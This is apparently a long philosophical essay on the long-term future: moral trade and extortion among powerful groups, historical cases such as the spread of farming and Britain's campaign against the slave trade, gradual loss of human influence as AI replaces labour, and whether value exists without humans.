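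For this to work, at least some people with power must care about what is really good and have roughly the right idea of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this minority could be as small as one in a million. The groups must also want different things. For example, one might want beautiful places and another raw materials, or one might want benefits soon while another is willing to wait. Finally, the groups must be able to keep their promises, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make much easier through unbreakable contracts.

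Trade is much harder between groups that both value each extra galaxy as much as the last, since whatever one gains the other loses. Both could still gain if they found a way of life that suited them both, such as a society of very happy and very wise people. Suppose a galaxy used this way is worth 80% as much to each group as one devoted entirely to its own ideal, and the groups begin with 90% and 10% of the galaxies. They could share 40% of the galaxies and leave the other 60% to the larger group. The larger group would then get 92% of the value it would get from having every galaxy to itself, up from 90%, and the smaller group would get 32%, up from 10%. But if shared galaxies were worth only 30% as much to each group, no such deal would benefit both.

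Groups with similar values may have less to offer each other than groups with very different ones. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god would compete for everything. Either could probably make a better deal with environmentalists who mainly want to leave some planets alone.

People who wanted to do good with every galaxy would therefore compete mainly with others who had unlimited ambitions. The authors guess that if altruists made up 1 in 1,000 of the population, they would make up about 1 in 100 of the people with such ambitions. If all these people had equal power and everyone else had sold their claims, the altruists would get about 1% of the galaxies for sale. Some of the altruists might also be wrong about what is good.

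The timing of the bargain could make a large difference. People who are worried about food, safety and illness might give up their claims to distant galaxies in exchange for very little. Once they had everything they needed, some might start to want galaxies, and an altruistic minority would have to offer far more for them. Bargaining early would help the minority get a larger share, but it would leave them less time to find out whether their moral views were right.

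Concentrated power could prevent moral trade altogether. If one person in a thousand held the right moral view, a group of ten randomly chosen rulers would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone who held it. Even without dictators, a majority could vote to ban something that mattered enormously to a minority and hardly at all to anyone else.

### Threats and the value of the future

People can also bargain by threatening to make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gave her some of his property. Whether or not he gave in, he would probably wish that Alice had never existed. Callous people find blackmail easier, so good people could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

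Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise very good future. Suppose that 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats and the other 99% to creating good things. If a unit of resources can do 50 times as much harm as good, the total is 99 − 50 = 49, so about half the value is lost. If it can do 100 times as much harm, the future is slightly worse than nothing. Some moral views limit how much good and bad can count, and count the two separately. On such a view, a large enough universe could reach both limits, and if the limits were equal, the good and bad would cancel out.

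A law against threats would help if everyone accepted it, but anyone who expected to profit from extortion would have a reason to refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely and little public research exists, partly because publishing it might give people ideas for threats. This is a serious gap in the case for moral trade, since the technology that lets people make unbreakable promises might also let them make unbreakable threats.

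Their arguments changed MacAskill's own estimate. In *What We Owe the Future*, he had thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and after further analysis settled on 5–10%. The figure is an informal judgement. Because it is an average, 10% could mean a one in ten chance of a nearly perfect future and a worthless one otherwise, or the certainty of a future that achieved a tenth of its potential.

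Even the top of that range leaves much room for improvement. If humanity had an 80% chance of survival, and the future would be worth 10% of its potential on average if we survived, its expected value would be 8% of its potential. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, while doubling the value of the futures in which people survive would raise it to 16%.

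## What history shows

Any estimate of how good the distant future will be is partly guesswork. But past contests between ways of life have lasted thousands of years, and researchers can use bones, DNA and old records to work out how some of them went.

### Farmers and foragers

Assadi uses farming as his main example of a future that competition produced and almost nobody chose. The example works only if farming spread even though it made life worse for most of the people who took it up.

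*Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, by the economist Samuel Bowles (2011), estimates how much food the first farmers got for an hour's work, using archaeological evidence and records of recent foragers and of farmers with only hand tools. It counts the hours farmers spent husking and grinding grain, and deducts for seed, storage losses, and the risk that one bad season could ruin a village that depended on two crops. According to a summary from the Santa Fe Institute (2011), foragers were about 50% more productive. The comparison probably overstates the early farmers' relative productivity, since modern crops yield far more than the first ones did and modern foragers mostly live on poor land. Farming's advantage was that it produced more food per acre.

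Early farmers may also have been less healthy. Several studies found that they were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers who lived in western Europe before them. But migrants brought farming to Europe, and they might have been short for genetic reasons. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than earlier foragers. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 cm, which could easily be due to chance. Only 23 of the skeletons predated farming. Another team compared whole populations and found no drop in height.

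Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 skeletons for *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming in Central/Southeast Europe* and found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents. It also suggests that small bodies may partly reflect a shift of energy from growth to having children. By one estimate, births per woman in the Levant rose from about 4.5 to 10.

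Something similar still happens among the Agta of the Philippines. According to *Demography of grandmothering*, settled Agta mothers, who farm more, have 7.7 children on average, while mobile mothers, who forage more, have 6.6. If children in both groups survived at the same rate and all kept their parents' way of life, the settled group would grow by about 17% relative to the mobile group each generation. If the groups started at the same size, the settled group would be nearly five times as large after ten generations.

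The DNA of early Europeans suggests that few foragers took up farming from their neighbours. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission*, simulated farmers and foragers who moved around, had children and sometimes learned from each other. They compared the results with ancestry estimates for 618 people from the period. The best match came when fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. More than three-quarters of later Europeans' ancestry came from the incoming farmers, but most would have come from foragers if they had taken up farming in large numbers.

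Those farmers seem to have prevailed mainly because there were more of them. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) estimates that farmers along the route through the Balkans had an effective population (roughly, the number who pass on genes) about five times that of foragers. The two groups lived alongside each other for many generations with limited competition. Fights over land may therefore have mattered less than Assadi suggests, at least on that route.

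Some foragers chose to farm, especially in the places where farming began. *Spread of the cycles* explains that foraging yields more food per hour than farming while people are few, but each extra hour of foraging yields less as the land fills up. Growing some crops then makes sense. Some societies later went back to foraging, but once farming had multiplied the population, there would not have been enough wild food for everyone to do so.

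The spread of farming supports Assadi's claim that competition can spread a way of life that leaves many people worse off. But the farmers did not need to be greedier or crueller than the foragers, so it is little evidence about whether bad values win. Whether farming seems to have been a mistake also depends on when it is judged. Someone looking back from 3000 BC could reasonably have called it a disaster, but modern medicine would not exist without it.

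### War and the growth of states

Once farming had spread, farming societies competed, and some grew into empires. Scholars have attributed this growth to public works and trade, class conflict, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and war. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested these explanations using Seshat, a historical databank, with data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900. It measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. It then tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 factors to find which factors in one century predicted these measures in the next.

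Farming and war came out on top. The best predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry, as in this equation for a society's size:

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W

S is a society's size in one century and S′ is its size in the next, on a scale where each point means a tenfold increase. A is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since the region adopted farming. W is 0 before iron weapons and cavalry arrive and 2 once a region has both. Their arrival adds 0.32 points within a century, which roughly doubles a society's size. The negative S² term slows growth as a society gets larger, so its size eventually levels off until something else changes.

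Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, and it spread from there. In each major region of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. Large states may have been better at making weapons, but that can't easily explain this sequence.

Public works, markets and moralising gods added little to the predictions, although Turchin and colleagues think they may help to hold a large state together. This counts against the idea that societies grow because they serve their members well. But one kind of goodness may still have helped societies survive, since the theory behind the result is that war eliminates those whose members can't cooperate. This fits what Socrates said about his band of robbers.

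Turchin and colleagues measured how much war a society faced only indirectly, by the variety of its weapons and armour. Other studies can't fully check the result if they use the same records, and *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity drew on the same database, Seshat. The equation can help predict an empire's size but not how it treats its slaves, and a large, complex society may be a terrible place to live.

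### Britain and the slave trade

Britain appears to have given up the profitable slave trade and then paid to stop its rivals from taking it over, which suggests that competition leaves some room for moral choice. In 1807, when Britain dominated both the Atlantic slave trade and the world's sugar production, Parliament banned British participation in the trade. The Royal Navy then spent about sixty years trying to end it everywhere.

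Historians disagree about how much Britain gave up by abolishing the slave trade. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the trade, and later against slavery itself, because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less important to an industrial economy. On this view, Britain gave up little that it still wanted. Seymour Drescher argued the opposite in *Econocide* (1977), claiming that British slavery was at the height of its potential when the trade was abolished, and that a mass public campaign forced the government to act against the country's economic interests.

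After a decade of argument, a reviewer in the New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's case. But the reviewer thought Drescher should have distinguished more clearly between profits and the colonies' deeper weaknesses, since an unbalanced economy can still make money. Petley has since traced the planters' difficulties back to the 1780s, and Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, reopened the question of whether the sugar industry's troubles influenced the 1807 vote. A glut of sugar had pushed prices down in the years before the vote, which may have made a ban on importing more slaves easier to accept.

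Even if Williams was right about 1807, he would still have to explain why Britain kept paying to suppress the slave trade. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimated that more than 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost an average of nearly 2% of national income a year from 1807 to 1867. They call it the most expensive example of international moral action in modern history. The income figure includes economic losses as well as government spending, so it depends on how much business Britain would otherwise have done.

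In 1850 Parliament rejected a proposal to withdraw the naval patrols against the slave trade, by 232 votes to 154. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. Part of Britain's motive may have been to deny its rivals cheap labour after giving up its own supply. But in 1846 Parliament began to phase out the tariffs that protected British colonies from slave-grown foreign sugar, which a government devoted to the planters would hardly have done.

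Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade would have achieved much less without the world's strongest navy. Patrols alone did not stop the trade, and ships carried about three million people from Africa after 1807. In 1845 Britain gave its navy the power to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to do so. Brazil passed a law against the trade that year. It imported more than 50,000 slaves in 1849 but only about 3,000 in 1851. Brazil's own politics mattered too, but a weaker country with the same convictions could not have applied this pressure.

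In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez emphasises law as well as force. Britain signed treaties that set up international courts to judge captured ships, and these courts freed tens of thousands of people. She rejects the idea that industrial capitalism made the slave trade end on its own. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against turning Britain's campaign against the trade into a legend, and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. The British navy also fought China in the Opium Wars, which helped to keep the harmful opium trade going.

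Abolition therefore supports the view that power is neutral and the values of those who hold it decide the outcome. It only partly supports the idea that goodness has power of its own. Cohen's argument that slavery's injustice helped to undermine it may explain why so many Britons cared about ending it, but Britain's naval power did not come from opposing slavery.

### When rivals leave room for choice

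European foragers could do little about their growing farming neighbours, while Britain could spend a fiftieth of its income on a moral cause. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) helps explain the difference. Scholars had long disagreed about whether people shape technology or technology shapes society, and Dafoe argued that both could be right at different scales. Anyone who studies a single invention over ten years will find people arguing and changing their minds. Over centuries and across many societies, people's choices matter less, because societies that refuse whatever makes others richer or stronger tend to lose ground or copy their rivals. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism".

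Competition should therefore constrain people most when the advantage is large, rivals are close and losing means conquest or ruin. Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept tight control over guns and foreign trade for more than two centuries. They had ended the country's civil wars, and no foreign power was trying to invade. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand access to Japan, and within twenty years a new government had abolished the old lords' domains and introduced conscription. Western weapons had an even quicker effect in Hawaii, where several chiefdoms were close together. Turchin and colleagues describe how, soon after the weapons became available, Kamehameha I used them to unite the islands.

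When Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, it was an island with no serious naval rival, so it could bear the cost. If it had instead invested the 2% of national income that abolition cost each year, and earned 5% a year on it, its economy would have grown about 0.1 percentage points faster and been about 6% larger after sixty years. No rival could have exploited such a small difference in that time. But if a gap of 0.1 points lasted for ten thousand years, the faster-growing side would end up with nearly everything. Abolition shows that a strong country can act on its values for sixty years, but not whether it could do so for much longer.

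Societies still often make choices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and having more energy might make them more competitive. He also notes that religions and constitutions often keep features that bring no obvious advantage.

### Whether values follow energy

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, thinks competition shapes moral beliefs as well as states. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he recalls a Greek village in 1982 where he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the man said she didn't have a donkey. Morris was shocked, but came to think the man's values had made sense for most farmers for thousands of years.

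Morris argues that the way people get energy determines which kinds of society work best, and that values then adapt to suit those societies, so that each age gets the thought it needs. Foragers move around and own little, so they are hard to rule. They tend to value equality and tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming societies need people to do heavy work, respect property and obey orders, so farmers are more likely to accept kings, rich landlords and the authority of husbands. Societies that run on fossil fuels do best with educated people who can move between jobs and buy what others make. Their members tend to favour democracy and equality between the sexes, dislike violence and accept some inequality of wealth.

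Morris's book includes four replies to his argument. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that farming societies varied too much, and pointed to ancient Athens, where many farmers voted on laws and wars. Morris treats such trading cities as special cases. The historian Jonathan Spence thought the broad categories left out too much of what life was like for the people in them. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen to modern values if the energy supply collapsed.

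The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised a deeper problem. People who accept a king usually believe he has a right to rule. If they came to believe Morris's theory, and thought they obeyed only because obedience suits farming, they might stop obeying. So even if Morris can explain why people hold certain values, they can't simply replace their own reasons with his explanation. His explanation also doesn't establish whether those values are good. Morris might reply that he was trying to explain what most people have believed, and that a useful belief can spread without being true.

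The Gulf monarchies are a harder case for the view that a society's energy use shapes its values. They are among the world's largest users of energy per person, but they have not become democracies, and several rely heavily on migrant workers with few rights. Energy may matter less than how a society gets its income. A government that sells oil needs its citizens' skills and taxes much less than one that depends on factories and offices.

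Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people in a growing number of countries about religion, family, politics and trust. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the results show that industrialisation tends to move societies from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values, so that religion and obedience matter less. As work shifts from factories to knowledge and services, people also tend to move from "survival" to "self-expression" values, becoming more tolerant and more eager to take part in decisions.

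Countries are not all converging on the same values. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker found in a 2000 study of 65 societies that a country's religious history and any communist past clearly affected its values, even among countries of similar wealth. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that values in 76 countries had generally diverged since 1981, especially on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. Income is also unlikely to explain Danaher's example, in which Western liberal communities tend to value the individual self and righteous anger, while Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the value of both.

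On some questions, such as slavery and democracy, public standards have clearly converged over the last two centuries. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against treating this as proof of moral progress, because people with modern values will naturally approve of a trend towards those values. They offer three explanations for the convergence that don't require anyone to have discovered what is good.

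One explanation for the spread of liberal values is that they spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Another explanation, close to Morris's view, is that liberal and egalitarian societies do better economically under modern conditions. A third is that global trade and the fear of war reward countries and groups for conforming. In 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, the Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Britain similarly pressured other countries to give up the slave trade, so part of the moral agreement about slavery began with naval force.

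These explanations predict different things. If liberal values spread by chance, countries that industrialised without much contact with the West would have kept other values. If industrialisation encourages liberal values, such countries would have become more liberal anyway. If the values spread mainly through pressure to conform, countries' values would have diverged when the pressure eased. The survey can't fully separate these explanations, because nearly every country industrialised while it was trading with, copying or fighting Western powers. The recent divergence is some evidence against the idea that growing wealth alone makes everyone liberal.

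MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people tend to overlook ways the world may have become worse. They point to factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, and to the growth of prisons. The shift to smaller families could also count as a loss for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people.

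### If human labour loses its value

If liberal values spread because modern economies need educated and willing workers, they may lose that support once machines do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI took over these roles, people could gradually lose influence without any machine rebelling. Voting and other formal controls might remain, but they would be harder to use against institutions that no longer depended on voters.

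Roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries comes from income taxes and social security contributions, mostly on people's earnings. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could tax AI companies instead and would have less reason to fear a strike. The companies could then use their money to influence the government, making it harder for voters to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence in one area would spread to others in this way.

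Critics reply that people could keep control if AI systems reliably did what their owners and users wanted. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and receive a large share of public spending. With loyal AI advisers, ordinary people could notice that they were losing influence and organise to stop it. This is a good reply for people who already have property or secure rights. Those who own nothing would depend on the votes and goodwill of others. A country that spent heavily on its citizens might also worry about falling behind one that spent everything on machines.

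Oil states show that the outcome can depend on whether democracy or oil wealth came first. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. In many other countries, oil money helped rulers keep power they had never had to share. But Norway's government still needed nurses, teachers and soldiers, so its example is only a partial guide to a country whose government needs hardly anyone.

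Valuable labour has not always protected the people who do it. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, workers were scarce almost everywhere. In England many peasants won higher wages and serfdom gradually disappeared, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Slave owners bought people precisely because their work was valuable. Scarce workers seem to gain only if they can leave, organise or find allies, so the value of labour can't explain modern rights by itself. Rights might therefore outlast the need for workers if people had secured other ways to defend them. No large society has yet had to try this, so it is unclear how likely it is.

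### One planet, a few thousand years

We can learn more from a historical pattern if it has occurred independently many times. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that people developed farming villages separately in about a dozen regions, and that wealth became more unequal in most societies as they relied more on farming. If the same thing happened in all of 12 independent cases, a researcher could be 95% confident that it would happen at least 78% of the time in similar conditions, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. With only one case, the lower limit would be 5%.

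The industrial revolution happened once and then spread, so it is much closer to one case than to a dozen. The same is true of the campaign to end the slave trade by Britain, then the dominant naval power. Historians can still learn a lot from such events by studying votes, letters and prices, but they can't rerun the nineteenth century with China or Russia in Britain's place. Even Turchin's 35 regions were not fully independent, because horses, iron and armies moved between them.

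We can also learn little from history about agents that copy themselves exactly, keep the same values for millions of years or live too far apart to attack each other, because everyone in these cases was a mortal human whose children could disagree with them. A growth advantage of 1% per generation hardly shows after ten generations, which is roughly how long liberal societies with modern industry have existed. Their survival so far is therefore weak evidence about whether their values could survive a small, permanent disadvantage.

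## Whether value and morality need human beings

Every contest in that history was between people or the ways of life they followed. If humanity died out, the stars and most of the animals would probably still be there, and the universe could easily seem amoral. "Amoral" can mean at least three things here. The universe might be valueless, with nothing in it good or bad; agentless, with nobody in it who acts for moral reasons; or directionless, with nothing in it that tends to make things better.

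A universe can be valueless, agentless or directionless without being the other two. A planet of animals that feel pleasure and pain but can't think about right and wrong is agentless, but it isn't valueless if pain is bad, and it isn't directionless if evolution there is slowly producing happier animals. A planet of decent people where each war undoes the last generation's reforms is only directionless.

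A valueless universe with moral agents in it is harder to imagine. Suppose that only feelings are good or bad, and that a universe contains minds that feel nothing but keep their promises because they believe they should. Nothing there is good or bad yet, though someone is acting for moral reasons. This universe could even have a direction, if its laws made it likely that creatures with happy lives would evolve later. (The example assumes that keeping a promise can be right without making anything better, which many followers of Kant accept.)

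### Beauty that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing could be good without a connection to a mind. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he wrote that although people call landscapes beautiful, nobody would think it rational to create beauty in nature if no one could ever look at it. He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without any. He accepted that an artist may work without thinking of an audience, but he believed that most people, on reflection, would think beauty and knowledge worth pursuing only if they made human lives happier or better.

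G. E. Moore quoted this passage in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replied that he did consider it rational. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever lived in or seen, and nobody ever could. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, combined so well that nothing jars, and the other is a single heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist than the ugly one, and said we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing more valuable. He admitted that the beautiful world would be better still with people to enjoy it, but if it is even slightly better than the ugly one without them, Sidgwick was wrong.

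Moore's example is hard to judge because anyone who imagines the two worlds is, in a sense, looking at them. A sunset is red only to something with eyes, and mountains form a pleasing composition only from some vantage point. Filth disgusts us, probably because it can carry disease, but it attracts dung beetles. Without any point of view, the choice is between two arrangements of matter, and it is much less obvious which is better. Moore could reply that people care about many things they will never see, such as whether their great-grandchildren will be happy, but that example still includes someone who experiences the happiness.

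Even Moore gave unseen beauty very little weight. In "The Ideal", the last chapter of the same book, he wrote that by far the most valuable things we know are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. By the time he wrote *Ethics* (1912), he doubted that anything could be good in itself unless it included some feeling.

Values that are small individually can still be a problem if their total is large. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane 2013) points out that if the Grand Canyon is valuable even when nobody sees it, so are the canyons of Mars and probably trillions of others on unnamed planets. Kahane puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 3 × 10^23. If each star had just one fine canyon worth a trillionth of a human life, together the canyons would be worth 300 billion lives, more than twice the number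 of people who have ever lived.

Kahane finds this absurd. He thinks God should clearly choose a rather flat universe with living, feeling beings over a lifeless one full of magnificent chasms. We could avoid the absurdity by denying that unseen beauty has any value, or by giving it a lower rank of value, so that no amount of it could outweigh the value of beings who think and feel. If it had a lower rank, unseen beauty would matter only when two worlds were otherwise equal. Moore could accept this, since his two worlds are equal in every other respect, but it would make a lifeless universe of chasms very nearly valueless.

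### Routley's last man

Richard Routley, a philosopher working in Australia, built his example around living things instead of scenery. In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), he attacked the principle that people may do as they like as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. Suppose the last man on Earth kills every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. The principle permits this, because there is no other person left to harm. Routley thought the killing was clearly wrong, and concluded that Western ethics needed new principles.

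In another version, a whole generation knows it will be the last because radiation has left everyone infertile. These people humanely kill the wild animals and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps just to distract themselves from their extinction. They hurt no future people either.

One objection is that Routley's story includes animals. Someone who thinks only feeling creatures matter can condemn the last man for cutting short millions of lives that might have been pleasant. To find out whether plants matter too, we have to imagine him felling the last trees after the animals are gone. Many people still object to this, though perhaps less strongly.

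Another objection is that we may disapprove of the man rather than the loss. Thomas Hill, an American philosopher, wrote in 1983 about a neighbour who cut down a beautiful old avocado tree and covered his whole garden with asphalt. Hill suggested asking what sort of person would do this, instead of whether the tree had rights or value of its own. The last man may similarly lack humility, or the ability to appreciate what isn't useful to him.

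Changing the story helps separate the two explanations. Suppose the last man dies peacefully without harming anything, and a week later lightning burns down the same trees. If this is as great a loss as his felling them would have been, the trees matter in themselves. If it isn't bad at all, people disliked his conduct. I don't know how most readers would answer, and we can't find out from Routley's original story, because it always has a person in it.

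### Animals with nobody to help them

Animals are a simpler counterexample to the idea that nothing would be good or bad without us. When a lion catches a zebra, the pain is bad for the zebra whether or not anyone is watching. The lion does nothing wrong, because it can't ask itself whether it ought to eat something else. A world with lions and zebras but no people would therefore contain moral patients and no moral agents. Earth was probably like this for hundreds of millions of years.

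Some philosophers would object that pain can't be bad unless someone judges it to be. Bernard Williams held that all value is subjective. On this view, to use an example from Aeon's *Just a recent blip in the cosmos, are humans insignificant?* (2017), Mozart's *Requiem* is valuable only insofar as we judge it to be. This might seem to imply that nothing would have value if no one were left to judge it.

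Value could come from human attitudes and still be found where there are no humans. Kahane uses the example of a prehistoric mammal dying in agony. Someone who thinks all value comes from human attitudes can still call that agony bad, although it happened millions of years before humans existed. She can also say now that it will be bad if koalas burn in a forest fire long after the last human has died.

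It is much less clear whether the animals' lives would be good on the whole. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, and if the cod population is stable, only about two of her offspring will survive to breed. If the young fish that starve or get eaten can suffer, there could be far more misery in the sea than contentment. A world of wild animals would then contain plenty of value, but most of it would be negative. But factory farms are among the worst places an animal can live, and they would close if people disappeared.

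### The beings who respond to reasons

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes three ways humanity could lose its potential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a civilisation that survives but stays locked into a terrible form. The book is mostly about humanity, but Ord doesn't think that only people matter. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that he concentrates on humans because they are the only beings on Earth who can respond to moral arguments. If we had never evolved, he said, chimpanzees would not have worked out how to share resources among species or prevent suffering. Derek Parfit made much the same point in *On What Matters* (2011), in a passage that *Ethics of existential risk* quotes, and added that we may be the only rational beings in the universe.

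Ord starts from the claim that other species matter for their own sake. As the Sun gets brighter, Earth will become too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years, and nearly every species will die out. No other animal can foresee this or do anything about it. People could shade the planet, which Ord thinks might keep it habitable for about 7 billion years, or take other species to planets around other stars. So humans have enormous instrumental value, even for someone who cares no more about people than about other animals. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *The Precipice*, Ord said that what we do could affect other species "for better or for worse".

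Some animals seem to care about each other. In 1964 Jules Masserman and his colleagues reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could pull two chains for food, one of which also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most accepted less food to avoid giving the shock, and one stopped pulling either chain for 12 days. But sympathy for another monkey is a much more limited ability than being able to notice that the Sun is getting brighter and ask what one owes to fish. Ord's argument requires only that this larger ability be unique to humans.

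A more serious difficulty is that preserving the biosphere may do more harm than good. If most wild animals have bad lives, another 6 billion years of them would be a disaster, and it would have been better if we had not helped. Ord could reply that people might also learn to improve wild animals' lives, which nothing else on Earth could attempt. That is true, but it makes the value of our survival depend on what people will want to do, and so far they have put much more effort into using animals for food than into helping them.

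### How value came to seem destructible

For most of Western history, hardly anyone worried that the world might go on without value. The historian Thomas Moynihan argues that people assumed value was indestructible. They told plenty of stories about the end of the world, but in those stories the end completed some moral plan, usually by rewarding the good and punishing the wicked, and justice survived in gods, spirits or an afterlife.

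Many ancient philosophers also believed that everything possible happens sooner or later. Aristotle thought that people had probably perfected, lost and rediscovered each art and science many times. If so, no loss is permanent, and the total amount of good never really changes.

People kept this belief despite discoveries that challenged it. In the early 1600s astronomers saw spots on the Sun, which suggested that suns might decay and die, along with any planets that depended on them. Bernard de Fontenelle replied in 1686 that new stars replace the old ones, and concluded that no species could truly die out. Others supposed that a species lost on one planet would reappear on another.

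Moynihan dates the first worries about human extinction to about 300 years ago, when poets and philosophers began to imagine nature carrying on without us. Kant wrote that without human beings the whole of creation would be "a mere waste". By 1874 Sidgwick had described allowing humanity to die out as the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. In 1865 Rudolf Clausius introduced the idea of entropy, which removed the hope that the universe would always start again. Entropy implies that the energy available for useful work is running down, so anything good that needs energy must come out of a limited supply.

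The old assumption had not quite disappeared by 1958. That year, Bertrand Russell argued that even a worldwide tyranny would be better than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because only extinction was irreversible. The philosopher Sidney Hook replied that he found it hard to see how we could owe anything to people who might never be born, and that if there were souls waiting for bodies, perhaps they could find them elsewhere. Hook was mocking the idea of such souls, but Moynihan thinks that relying on "elsewhere" is closer to theology than anything Russell had said.

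In 1984, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. If Earth could support 8 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 80 million billion future lives, about ten million times the number of people the smaller war would kill. The comparison depends on the assumptions that the survivors of the smaller war would recover and that a life nobody gets to live counts as a loss. Hook doubted the second assumption.

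Moynihan allows that humans may not be the only valuable things in the universe, but says they are the only known beings who can evaluate it. He also says that value is "made", which could mean two things. One is that people make valuable things, such as hospitals and symphonies, which is certainly true, and those would stop appearing if we died out. The other is the much stronger claim that nothing would be valuable unless people made it so. His history shows why extinction came to seem like a permanent loss, but the world that Enlightenment poets imagined going on without us still had animals in it, and what happened to them would still matter.

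### If nobody else is out there

Kahane thinks that people who feel humanity doesn't matter when they look at the night sky are confusing size with importance. A person in agony suffers just as much in a vast empty hall as in a cupboard. Her pain would be less significant if the hall were full of other people in agony, because they would deserve attention too. He therefore measures a thing's cosmic significance by how much attention it would deserve from someone who took everything in the universe into account.

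Such an observer would find almost nothing to care about in most of space, since it doesn't matter in itself if a lifeless planet explodes. So if life exists only on Earth, everything that matters is here, and what people do could decide whether the universe as a whole is good or bad. We would be important because the rest of the universe is empty, even though that emptiness makes us feel unimportant. Kahane adds that being the only minds of our kind might make us more valuable, as a damaged ancient statue is worth more if no others like it survive.

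All this assumes we are alone in the universe. Suppose people account for 60% of the value on Earth and other animals for the rest. If we are alone, people also account for 60% of the value in the universe. If there are a thousand other planets, each with as much value as ours, that falls to about 0.06%. The Uehiro Centre (2016) notes in a blog post that finding out whether we are alone wouldn't directly change how we ought to live. But whether we are alone does affect what share of the universe's value would be lost if we destroyed ourselves.

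The 60% is also open to question. Kahane's argument requires people to matter much more than other animals, and he says nearly everyone agrees they do, whether because of reason, love, morality or a greater capacity for wellbeing. But other animals vastly outnumber people. If the sea held 10 trillion fish and each mattered a thousandth as much as a person, the fish would together matter more than all 8 billion of us. Kahane could instead appeal to what people can do. Even if most of the value on Earth belonged to fish, people could protect or destroy it, and the fish couldn't.

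We could be important in this way without being good. Kahane says that if we are alone and make Earth a hell, we will have made the universe bad. He considers our possible significance a responsibility rather than a source of pride, since it takes little to matter more than cosmic dust.

### Wishing for a kinder universe

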